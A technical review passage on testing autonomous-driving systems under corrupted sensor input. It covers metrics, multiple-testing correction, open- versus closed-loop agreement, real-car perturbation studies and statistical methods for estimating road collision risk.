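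Whether the driving score falls when a car slows down depends on the scoring rules. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two sets of rules for Bench2Drive. One multiplies the score by 0.70 for every slow-driving infraction, so a car that completes a route with three of them scores 34. The other reports speed separately, so the same drive scores 100. A robustness curve could therefore fall steeply under the first set of rules and stay flat under the second.

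The remedy is to record collisions, stops and successes as separate outcomes and draw a curve for each.

### Failure-boundary profiles

Bulat and colleagues test driving agents in stepped scenarios, such as ever narrower gaps between parked cars, without altering the sensor data. They use one curve for *commitment*, the probability that the agent attempts the passage, and another for *competence*, the probability that it passes without contact. The point where a curve crosses 50% is a *failure boundary*. If the outcomes at some step are mixed, they estimate the boundary with a logistic curve. If the outcome changes completely between two neighbouring steps, they report those two steps as the range.

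Each variant is labelled with the right decision. A gap is passable if it is at least 2.30 m wide, which is the car's width of 1.84 m plus allowances for mirrors and clearance. The software measures the gap, then places the objects in the simulator and checks that they stay in place. Of 23 candidate objects, 7 passed the earlier checks but failed this one because they tipped over, rolled away or sank into the road. For left turns across oncoming traffic, the researchers measure the time between passing cars in the recorded runs. A gap is usable if it leaves enough time to cross from a standstill, plus half a second.

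The labels make it possible to score the decisions:

decision accuracy = ½ × ( share of clean passes where passage is possible + share of stops where it is not )

An agent that always stops scores 0.5. Results for six of the seven agents were:

| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy | 95% interval | Stops in 12 runs at blocked gaps between parked cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 79.8 | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.81 | 12 |
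| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.68 | 12 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 11 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.36 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.57 | 12 |

The driving score gives points for progress, so an agent can score higher by pushing past an obstacle than by stopping in front of it. At the blocked gaps, SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2 points, while the agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. TransFuser++, which stopped at every blocked gap, has the lowest driving score in the table, and BridgeDrive has the third-highest despite having the lowest decision accuracy.

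The curves also show whether an agent attempts gaps it cannot pass cleanly. TFv6 attempts the gap between the parked cars down to a width of about 2.82 m and passes cleanly down to about 2.84 m, so its decisions match its ability. SimLingo attempts every gap, even a fully closed one, but passes cleanly only when the gap is at least about 3.38 m wide.

Some profiles are not monotonic, so a single boundary would not describe them. In a test with a vending machine and two waste bins beside the road, TFv6 did not pass the objects in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing reached into its lane. It passed cleanly in every run only when the objects reached furthest into the lane.

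Decision accuracy can also rise while some decisions get worse. When Bulat and colleagues retrained a warehouse robot on demonstrations, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. It went through every passable gap but no longer stopped at any blocked one. The labels also depend on chosen constants, and changing the minimum width or the time margin reordered the middle-ranked driving agents but not the best and worst.

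A tester could apply the method to fog, with visibility on the horizontal axis. The label would be harder to define because fog does not physically block the road. The tester would have to decide at which visibility the car should stop, given its speed and stopping distance.

### Fifty tests and Holm's correction

A study that compares each of 50 corrupted conditions with the clean one performs 50 significance tests. If no corruption had any effect, about 2.5 of them would still give p < 0.05 by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one such result would be 92%.

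Holm's correction keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose five corruptions at one severity level give these results:

| Corruption | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
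| Lost camera | 0.004 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | yes |
| Noise | 0.011 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | yes |
| Fog | 0.015 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | yes |
| Darkness | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.0250 | no |
| Glare | 0.200 | not compared | no |

Without correction, four corruptions would count as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.05/5 for every test, and only the lost camera would count as significant. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose k of the corruptions have no effect. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k tests remain, so its threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k p-values to fall below 0.05/k, which has a probability of at most k × 0.05/k = 5%.

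Correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 50 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.001 to count as significant, and reaching 80% power at that level takes about 2.2 times as many runs as at 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and in the example it would also count the result for darkness as significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of AI chat systems, applies this method to its main tests and labels the rest exploratory.

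Another option is to name one comparison before the runs, such as the trend over all fog levels or the difference between two systems in their mean success rate over the whole grid. That test needs no correction. The tester can still publish the other results as exploratory findings that a new set of runs would have to confirm. If the tester instead picks the most striking of 50 cells after the runs and calls it the main comparison, the risk of a false positive is again 92%.

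## Do results from corrupted recordings hold in closed-loop and real driving?

Most corruption tests use recordings because they are fast to run and every system gets the same frames. A result from these tests matters on the road only if it also holds when the car acts on its own predictions and when real rain or glare replaces the simulated version.

### How errors build up when the car drives itself

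A simple model shows what a recording leaves out. Let eₙ be the car's sideways distance from its proper line after its nth decision:

eₙ₊₁ = a × eₙ + b

Here b is the new error that each decision adds, and a is the share of the existing offset that remains after the planner has reacted to it. With b = 5 cm, the result depends heavily on a:

| a | Planner's reaction to an existing offset | Offset after 20 decisions |
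|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | removes a fifth of it | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 | ignores it | 1.00 m |
| 1.1 | increases it | 2.86 m |

An open-loop test measures b but not a, because the human driver kept the car on its line in every recorded frame. A corruption that mainly weakens the planner's corrections may therefore barely affect open-loop results. Conversely, noise that changes with every frame can cause large open-loop errors but do little harm to a moving car. For example, if the 5 cm error changes direction at random with every decision, a planner with a = 0.8 keeps the typical offset at about 8 cm, because most of the errors cancel out.

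Tests on recordings also fail to detect delays, for a similar reason. A path that arrives half a second late has the same L2 error as one that arrives on time, but at 50 km/h the car travels about 7 m in that time. The large losses that *SWIFT* measured under delayed commands could appear only in closed loop.

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran driving models trained on recordings in closed-loop simulations of increasing length. These models plan several seconds ahead but carry out only the start of each plan before making a new one. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulation lasted longer than the planned path. Part of the loss came from unfamiliar images, and a correction step largely repaired that part. The larger part came from training that rewards copying a whole recorded path, and it remained when the images were right.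 Cleaning up a foggy image could therefore restore a model's open-loop score without restoring its closed-loop driving.

Closed-loop driving can also make a corruption less harmful, because a car that detects obstacles later can slow down enough to stop in time. The slower car also makes more decisions per metre.

The effects of excess caution can also build up over a route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes a planner that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds and loses about 2% of its open-loop progress score. On a simulated route, the same slowness makes the car miss a green light, wait through the red phase, incur penalties for slow driving, run out of time and score near zero.

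### Which open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

The same study, by Yiru Wang and colleagues at Bosch, collected published results of 15 driving systems. Eight of them had both a PDM Score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, and a driving score on Bench2Drive. For L2 error, the researchers used a separate group of seven systems. They compared the order of the systems under each measure with Spearman's rank correlation:

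ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n the number of systems. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

| Open-loop measure | Systems | ρ with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| L2 error | 7 | −0.36 |
| PDM Score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress (part of the PDM Score) | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area (part) | 8 | 0.71 |
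| Time to collision (part) | 8 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision (part) | 8 | 0.45 |

L2 is an error, so its correlation with driving score would be near −1 if it were a good predictor. The paper reports −0.36 (p = 0.43), and the seven pairs it prints give an even weaker correlation. Their squared rank differences sum to 64, so ρ = 1 − 384/336 = −0.14. UniAD had the smallest L2 error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

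The PDM Score did much better, putting only three of the 28 pairs of systems in the wrong order. SafeDrive is in two of those pairs. It had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight systems and ranked third on the PDM Score, but only fifth in closed loop. The researchers attribute this to slow, cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises more heavily. They also note that a car that cuts in sharply may avoid a collision in NAVSIM, where traffic doesn't react, whereas in Bench2Drive the vehicle behind it may brake or swerve.

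With only eight systems, the approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.98 for progress's correlation of 0.90, and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for collision avoidance's correlation of 0.45. The data therefore don't show that progress predicts closed-loop driving better than collision avoidance does. One model's driving score also varies by about five points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run. The L2 comparison used a stricter scoring protocol and shares only three systems with the other group.

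A corruption test compares a system with itself rather than ranking unrelated designs. *iPad* (2025) came closer to this kind of comparison by testing 20 checkpoints from each of two versions of an end-to-end driving model. Checkpoints with better open-loop progress scores drove better on Bench2Drive, but those with better open-loop collision and time-to-collision scores drove worse, perhaps because the recorded traffic did not react to the car.

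All these correlations come from clean data. There is less evidence for corrupted input, and it is mixed. He and colleagues found no useful relation between L2 error and closed-loop safety when they altered the camera image in 15 ways. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adaptation to severe noise reduced many open-loop errors, though some scenarios got worse. It also raised the closed-loop driving score of all five models. The direction of the effect therefore held in closed loop, but the evidence comes from the same ten routes and selected configurations as the study's collision counts.

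### Disturbing the car instead of its cameras

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well planners recover by disturbing the car's movement directly, adding noise to the planner's acceleration and steering commands at every step. They used nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator built from recorded drives, which gives the planner a list of objects and a map rather than images. The noise had three levels, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians per second for the steering rate.

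One type of noise was independent from step to step, like mechanical jitter. The other changed slowly, like a crosswind or misaligned wheels, and followed the rule

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − θ × xₖ × Δt + σ × √Δt × εₖ

with θ = 2 per second, where Δt is the time step and εₖ a fresh random number. The term with θ pulls the disturbance back towards zero, so it loses its memory over about half a second.

Canevaro and colleagues use the same three values of σ for both types of noise so that readers can compare them, but equal σ does not mean equal strength. The slow noise settles at a standard deviation of σ/√(2θ), which here equals σ/2, so at any moment it is half as strong as the jitter. But its errors keep the same direction for longer, so they add up to a larger change in speed. At the highest level and ten steps per second, ten seconds of uncorrected noise would typically change the car's speed by 1.5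 m/s for the jitter and about 2.3 m/s for the slow noise.

Planners trained to imitate human drivers drifted persistently under the slow noise. Canevaro and colleagues attribute this to training data with few examples of recovery, because human drivers rarely stray far from their line. CaRL, a planner trained by trial and error in simulation, lost at most 8% of its score. The rule-based planner mostly lost progress and had the fewest collisions, which fits the idea that a car can trade speed for safety. The study's large drop of up to 76% came from driving in unfamiliar cities, not from the noise. The noise is a stand-in for real faults and does not copy those of any particular vehicle.

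Simulators built from a car's own recordings contain only the road users that its sensors could see. If the planner steers the car off the recorded path, the car may drive through a space where a hidden cyclist stood, and the simulator will register no collision. This problem gets worse as the car drifts farther from the path, so strong disturbances could look safer than they are.

### A real car on a 450 m street

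*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Stefano Carlo Lambertenghi, Matthias Weil and Andrea Stocco, tests 41 camera and 31 lidar corruptions in three stages, from recordings to a full-size car. The researchers first corrupted a 128-second recording of 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans and measured how the outputs changed. They then replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to check whether each corruption ran fast enough. Finally, they injected the corruptions into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a public street with parked cars, three curves and no lane markings.

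The car used two separate driving systems. The camera system was a small neural network, trained on 150 drives along the same street, that turned one image into a steering command. The lidar system was a conventional chain of modules that detected obstacles and planned a path around them. The car always drove at 20 km/h, so it could not compensate for poor images by slowing down.

The speed check removed some of the most relevant conditions. Corrupting a camera image had to take less than 33 milliseconds, but simulating rain took 40 on average and fog took 288, so the researchers tested neither camera corruption on the road. For lidar, they replaced slow physical models of snow, rain and fog, some of which took more than 20 seconds per scan, with simple approximations.

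In the road tests, each corruption started at its highest level and moved down only after a failure. Of the 36 camera corruptions that were fast enough to use on the road, the car finished at the highest level with 21 and failed at one or more levels with the other 15. The table compares some of these results with the offline error, the mean squared change in steering-wheel angle at the worst level.

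| Camera corruption | Offline error (rad²) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 5.78 | unstable from the start at levels 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 2.27 | understeered at levels 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 1.88 | finished at level 5 |
| Histogram equalisation (altered contrast) | 1.30 | finished at level 5, with jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.73 | oversteered at levels 3 to 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.50 | oversteered at levels 3 to 5 |
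| Pixelation | 0.39 | oversteered at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | collided at level 5 |

Raindrops and altered contrast looked harmful offline, but the car completed its route with them. JPEG compression and pixelation looked mild offline but made the car lose control. The high-pass filter had one of the smallest offline errors, and the car drove 96% of the route before it hit something. A small average error doesn't rule out a sudden wrong command, and nearly all the camera corruptions turned the steering wheel by at least a sixth of a turn at some point in the recording.

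Six of the corruptions tested on the road had an average offline error above 1 rad² over the five severity levels, and all six made the car fail at level 3 or lower. Nine of the other 30 also caused a failure. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. These results suggest that offline tests can identify dangerous corruptions but can't show that the others are safe.

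Lidar results were harder to predict. At the worst level, the detector kept about 65% of its detections both when lidar points were randomly thinned and when whole beams were removed. The car finished its drive with the most heavily thinned data but collided at two of three levels with missing beams. With impulse noise, the detector kept about 95% of its detections, yet the car failed at all three levels. The researchers saw vehicles vanish from the detector's output and reappear moments later. Such gaps barely change an average over all frames, but the researchers suspect that they kept the planner from settling on a path.

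The rank correlation between offline error and failure on the road was 0.56 for the camera system (interval 0.46 to 0.64). For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61), and errors in the detected positions showed no clear relation to failure. The researchers also report that, for the camera system, none of the five worst combinations of corruption and severity offline were among the five worst on the road. However, the car apparently drove each combination only once, since the results list about as many outcomes as there were test drives. Each combination's failure rate is then either 0% or 100%, and more than 30 tie for worst, which makes the lack of overlap less informative.

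The study's main weakness is that it ran only one drive per combination. At 95% confidence, a single success is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 95%. The 119 drives with corrupted sensors lasted at most 80 seconds each, less than three hours in total. Failures also clustered at a few points, such as the start and the middle curves, so there were far fewer independent situations than drives. The camera system only steers, and it was tested on a street it saw in training. A model that plans a path from several cameras might react quite differently.

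**Training with corrupted images.** In a further experiment, the researchers trained the camera model on the original images plus one randomly corrupted copy of each. They then drove both versions in real conditions, three times each, and alternated between them:

| Real condition | Original model, routes finished | Retrained model, routes finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
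| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original model failed in 11 of 12 drives and the retrained one in none. Chance cannot plausibly explain this (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.00001), although 12 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. It is less certain that the corruptions caused the improvement. Retraining doubled the amount of data, the new model also drove more accurately in normal weather, and the study had no comparison model given equally long additional training on clean images. Some of the gain may therefore come from more training. The result is still the best evidence here that synthetic corruption has some value for real weather, but it concerns training rather than testing.

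### Does simulated weather act like real weather?

The same study allows a rough comparison, because the original camera model drove under both synthetic and real disturbances:

| Disturbance | Synthetic version | Real version |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | finished at level 5 | failed 3 of 3, two by oversteering and one by collision |
| Sun glare | finished at level 2, understeered above | failed 3 of 3, all collisions |
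| Dirt | finished at level 3, unstable start above | failed 3 of 3, two by oversteering and one by collision |

The synthetic dirt is a splatter pattern drawn over the image, and the real dirt is mud on the windscreen. The researchers did not design the two experiments for this comparison. The real drives covered the full street, while the synthetic ones began 70 m further along, and the two experiments took place in different weather and light. Still, the tests with synthetic raindrops did not predict three failures in real ones. Real drops may bend light in ways the simulation does not reproduce, or the wet road and dark sky that come with them may have caused the failures. The original model also failed on a wet road without drops on the windscreen.

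*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways a simulation can mislead. It creates *false confidence* if it is milder than reality, as the synthetic raindrops may have been, and misses real failures. It creates *false alarms* if it produces failures that don't occur on the road. A test set of only conditions in which the car really failed, like the three in the table, can't reveal false alarms, because finding them requires real conditions that the car handles well.

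Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality. About three quarters try to reduce it, mostly by making scenes, traffic or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies (26%) report measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those do not show that a difference in one area causes a difference in another. A fog simulator can therefore score well on image quality while it remains unknown whether a car would brake at the same moment in real fog.

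Fog is particularly hard to check. Panwar and colleagues observe that light and traffic also differ in real fog, that researchers don't control its density, and that there is usually no clear-weather recording of the same scene. A drop in accuracy from clear to foggy recordings could therefore have several causes. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) add that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are on the road in fog, so real foggy images contain fewer objects to detect.

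Mohamed and Huang built a fog simulator for camera and lidar data and trained object detectors on its output. In 440 comparisons, people preferred its images to those of an established simulator 93% of the time. The researchers then continued training the detectors on real foggy images. With the usual settings, training on simulated fog first made the detectors worse, because what they had learned from it did not suit real fog. It helped only when the learning rate was ten times higher, and then raised accuracy by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with training on real fog alone. Simulated fog that looks realistic to people can therefore differ from real fog in ways that affect a detector. The experiment doesn't show whether simulated fog lowers the accuracy of an already trained detector by the same amount as real fog.

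### Which results carry over?

On clean data, the PDM Score ranks most systems in the same order as closed-loop simulation, but L2 error does not. It is still an assumption that a system that handles simulated fog better than another will also handle real fog better. The real-car study couldn't test this because it had only one system per sensor and did not drive the retrained camera model under synthetic corruption. A direct test would drive several systems on the same roads in clear and foggy weather, add simulated fog to the clear recordings, and compare how much each system's performance drops in simulated and real fog. The test would need more than a few systems. With three, the two rankings would agree perfectly by chance one time in six, and with five, one time in 120.

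Failure types carry over only partly from synthetic to real corruption. Synthetic glare made the car understeer and real glare made it collide, but the two failures may be related, since a car that understeers on a street lined with parked vehicles can easily hit one. Synthetic dirt caused an unstable start, while real dirt caused trouble mid-route. The lidar system's failures were mostly collisions under almost every synthetic corruption, but the researchers did not drive it in real bad weather, so its failures there are unknown.

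There is no evidence that absolute rates carry over to other tests or to real driving, and scores can change even between two versions of one simulator test. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 on Bench2Drive under one set of rules for slow driving and 73.9 under another. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats good results on L2 error, PDM Score and Bench2Drive as three different claims, and advises researchers to use at least one test on real recordings and one in which traffic reacts. A collision rate of 10% in simulated fog is different from all three, and it depends on the routes, scoring rules and fog program used.

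## Can collision rates under corruption say how safe a vehicle is on the road?

A collision rate of 10% on foggy Bench2Drive routes applies only to those routes and to one density of fog. Ordinary roads have fewer hazards and mostly clear air. To estimate the risk on the road, a tester also needs to know how much the vehicle drives in each condition:

road risk = Σ e(c) × r(c), summed over all conditions c

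Here e(c) is the *exposure*, the share of the total distance that the vehicle drives in condition c, and r(c) is its number of collisions per kilometre in that condition. Each severity level of fog counts as a separate condition. Three invented vehicles show how the two factors combine:

| Vehicle | Share of distance in heavy fog | Collisions per million km, clear | Collisions per million km, fog | Overall | Share of collisions in fog |
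|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City car, small loss in fog | 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 1.001 | 0.2% |
| City car, severe loss in fog | 0.1% | 1 | 2,000 | 3.0 | 67% |
| Coastal shuttle, small loss in fog | 40% | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 57% |

Heavy fog doubles the city car's collision rate in the first row, but the overall rate rises by only 0.1%. If fog degrades the same car's driving severely, it collides once per 500 km of fog, and these collisions make up most of the total. Fog degrades the shuttle's driving no more than it does the city car's in the first row, but the shuttle drives in fog so often that most of its collisions happen there.

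If w is the share of driving done in fog and k is the ratio of the foggy to the clear collision rate, the overall collision rate is 1 + w(k − 1) times the clear rate. More than half of all collisions happen in fog when k exceeds (1 − w)/w, which is 999 if 0.1% of driving is in fog.

A benchmark full of hazards limits how large the ratio of corrupted to clean collision rates can be. If 4.5% of routes end in a collision under clean conditions, the ratio can't exceed about 22, because every route would then end in a collision. The ratio on the road could be much higher if fog makes the system fail in situations that are almost always harmless in clear weather, such as following another car.

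The operator can also reduce the exposure by excluding heavy fog from the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. This helps only if the car detects the fog in time and can stop safely.

### What is missing from the sum

Researchers can measure exposure by recording ordinary driving. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, used 63 hours of data from 20 drivers, who each drove a 50 km route six times. In the recordings, software found 297 cases of a vehicle cutting in, or 4.7 per hour, and 1,300 cases of a leading vehicle slowing down, or 20.6 per hour.

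Recordings of this length are too short to give a good estimate of how often rare weather occurs. At an exposure of 0.1%, 63 hours would contain about four minutes of heavy fog on average. Since fog comes in spells, most such recordings would contain none, and a few would contain an hour or more. Estimating the exposure to each of five fog levels would take much more data, perhaps visibility records from weather stations combined with records of when and where the vehicles drive. The share of rain in nuScenes can't be used instead, because its scenes were hand-picked.

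The scenarios in the sum must also occur in the same proportions as in real traffic, and those proportions change with the weather. Since fewer people drive or walk in fog, a test that adds fog to clear-weather traffic may contain the wrong mix of hazards.

Collision rates also count a slight bump and a fatal crash equally. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, estimated injuries separately with a formula for the probability that a frontal collision causes at least moderate injury:

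P(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.69 − 0.1 × Δv))

where Δv is the speed difference at impact. If Δv is in km/h, as the coefficients suggest, the probability is 0.9% at 20 km/h, 6% at 40 and 33% at 60. A corruption that delays braking could leave the collision rate unchanged but raise the impact speed from 20 to 40 km/h, which would multiply the number of injuries by seven.

### The mileage argument

A developer could avoid all these estimates by driving on real roads, where conditions occur in their natural proportions. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far the vehicles would have to go. In the United States, human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, an autonomous fleet would show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher after driving n miles without a death, where

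n ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

Testing for less serious events takes far less driving. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that a fleet does no worse. Kalra and Paddock conclude that road tests alone can't establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

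The human benchmark is uncertain, as Kalra and Paddock acknowledge. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes go unreported. The benchmark is also an average over all weather, so a developer would need the human rate in fog to claim that a system is as safe as human drivers in fog.

The argument also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes during the test. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with the conclusion but points out this assumption. A software update in the fifth year could therefore make the miles already driven less relevant.

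### Attempts to shorten the proof

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the required distance, starting from ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when no component is faulty.

One approach is to keep the road test but analyze it with a sequential test, which lets the tester check the results continuously. With an ordinary test, a tester who plans for zero deaths in 275 million miles and sees one after 250 million can't simply extend the test to 435 million miles, the distance needed if the test had been planned from the start to allow one death. A rule of extending the test after one death would give a fleet whose death rate is exactly at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues found, however, that sequential tests rarely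 shorten the minimum distance. If the chance of passing an unsafe system is set at 1%, the minimum distance is shorter than the ordinary test's only if the tester accepts a chance of about 92% or more of failing a good system.

Bayesian methods combine the test data with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the tester believed beforehand. With a flat prior, the requirement is again 275 million miles. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that puts more weight on very low rates, reduces it to about 176 million without any additional test data. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including earlier knowledge.

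Extreme-value analysis uses near misses, fitting a curve to the most dangerous moments and extrapolating to collisions. Studies that Betschinske and colleagues cite needed much less driving with this method, but the estimates depended strongly on how the researchers measured danger.

Splitting the hazardous event into parts is closer to what a corruption test offers. If a failure can occur only after some trigger, then

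rate of failures = rate of triggers × probability of failure per trigger

Testers can estimate the rate of triggers from road recordings and the probability of failure at a trigger from targeted tests. Suppose that a car drives 0.1% of its distance in heavy fog and has to brake for an obstacle once every 10 km there, which is one trigger per 10,000 km of total driving. If fog collisions may add at most 0.1 per million km, the car may fail at no more than one trigger in 1,000. For a combined confidence of at least 95%, each of the two estimates needs 97.5% confidence, so testers need −ln(0.025) / 0.001, or about 3,700, encounters in fog without a failure.

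A road test of the same claim would take 30 million km and contain about 3,000 such encounters, a number similar to the 3,700 in the targeted test. The targeted test leaves out the clear-weather driving between encounters, but it is valid only if its encounters resemble those on the road and the trigger rate is a reliable upper limit.

ISO 21448 also divides harm into stages. When a car brakes for no reason, harm requires another vehicle close behind, a driver who can't avoid the collision, and an impact hard enough to injure. If, for illustration, these have probabilities of 10%, 50% and 2%, only one false braking in 1,000 causes harm, so the permitted rate of false braking is 1,000 times the permitted rate of harm. Corruption can change these probabilities too, since the driver behind also sees less in fog.

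### Importance sampling, step by step

A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. *Importance sampling* oversamples the dangerous cases and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 leaves a very short gap, and that a car collides in 10% of these and never in the others. The true collision rate is one in 10,000 cut-ins. A tester who doesn't know this proceeds as follows:

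1. Describe real traffic. The probability of a short gap is f = 0.001.
2. Choose a more dangerous distribution for the test, for example f* = 0.5.
3. Run 2,000 simulations. About 1,000 have a short gap and about 100 end in a collision.
4. Give each collision the weight f / f* = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
5. Add the weights and divide by the number of simulations: 100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

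The estimate has a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million simulated cut-ins to reach the same precision, because 2,000 of them would contain only two short gaps on average.

The method can fail if the tester misjudges which cases are dangerous. Suppose the car also collides in one in 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, which doubles the true rate. The 1,000 ordinary cut-ins in the test would include no collision about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be half the true rate. If one collision did occur, its weight of 0.999 / 0.5 ≈ 2 would make the estimate more than five times the true rate. The estimates from many repeated tests would still average out to the true rate, but a tester usually runs only one test.

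The same weighting could turn test results from a grid of fog levels into an estimate of risk. A tester who drives a fifth of the routes at each of five levels would weight the results at each level by the share of real driving that happens at that level, divided by 0.2.

### The 2016 lane-change study

Zhao and colleagues were early in applying importance sampling to automated driving. They used 403,581 lane changes that instrumented cars recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. From the cases where the gap was closing, they modelled the speed of the vehicle cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision. An automatic search then found the distributions that produced dangerous events most efficiently.

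The simulated car had adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Three results, each with a target precision of ±20% at 80% confidence, were:

| Event | Equivalent ordinary driving | Simulated distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (car enters a zone around the other vehicle) | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

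For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of simulations from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the 2,770-fold saving comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes, which occurred only once every 7.6 miles.

The results cover only frontal collisions after a cut-in. The simulated car also used the gap and closing speed directly, without cameras that fog could affect. Still, the study shows how to turn a set of dangerous tests into a collision rate. Zhao and colleagues contrast this method with worst-case testing, which finds weaknesses but doesn't account for how often the worst cases occur.

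### Why more simulation doesn't correct the traffic model

The weights in importance sampling come from a model of traffic that researchers fit to a limited number of recordings. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, call the resulting error *input uncertainty*. They split the variance of the estimated collision rate ĝ into two parts:

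Var(ĝ) = Var( E[ĝ | θ̂] ) + E[ Var(ĝ | θ̂) ]

Here θ̂ stands for the fitted parameters of the traffic model. The first term comes from errors in θ̂, which only more recordings can reduce. The second comes from the randomness of the simulations and shrinks as their number grows.

A small error in a fitted model can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose that some measure of danger follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a crash occurs above 5. The true probability of a crash is 2.9 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is estimated as 1.05, a typical error with 200 observations, the model gives 9.6 in 10 million, more than three times the true probability. Running more simulations with the same model would not correct this, because the error comes from the estimated standard deviation.

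Huang and colleagues tested this on the same normal distribution. With 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored input uncertainty contained the true probability 1.8%, 6.3% and 19% of the time. They corrected this by drawing many plausible values of θ̂ and reweighting the existing simulations for each one. The corrected intervals contained the true probability about 94% to 95% of the time and required no new simulations.

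In a lane-change example with 12,304 recorded cut-ins, the corrected upper limit for the crash probability was about 1.5 times the uncorrected one. The corrected interval still assumes that the model uses the right type of distribution. In the 2016 study, two types fitted the time-to-collision data almost equally well, and Zhao and colleagues chose the simpler one. Two such distributions can agree on common cut-ins but differ greatly on the rare, dangerous ones.

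Exposure to fog has the same problem. If the city car with the severe loss has a fog exposure between 0.05% and 0.3%, its overall collision rate could be anywhere from 2 to 7 per million km. Driving more simulated routes in fog would not narrow that range.

### Comparison or safety claim?

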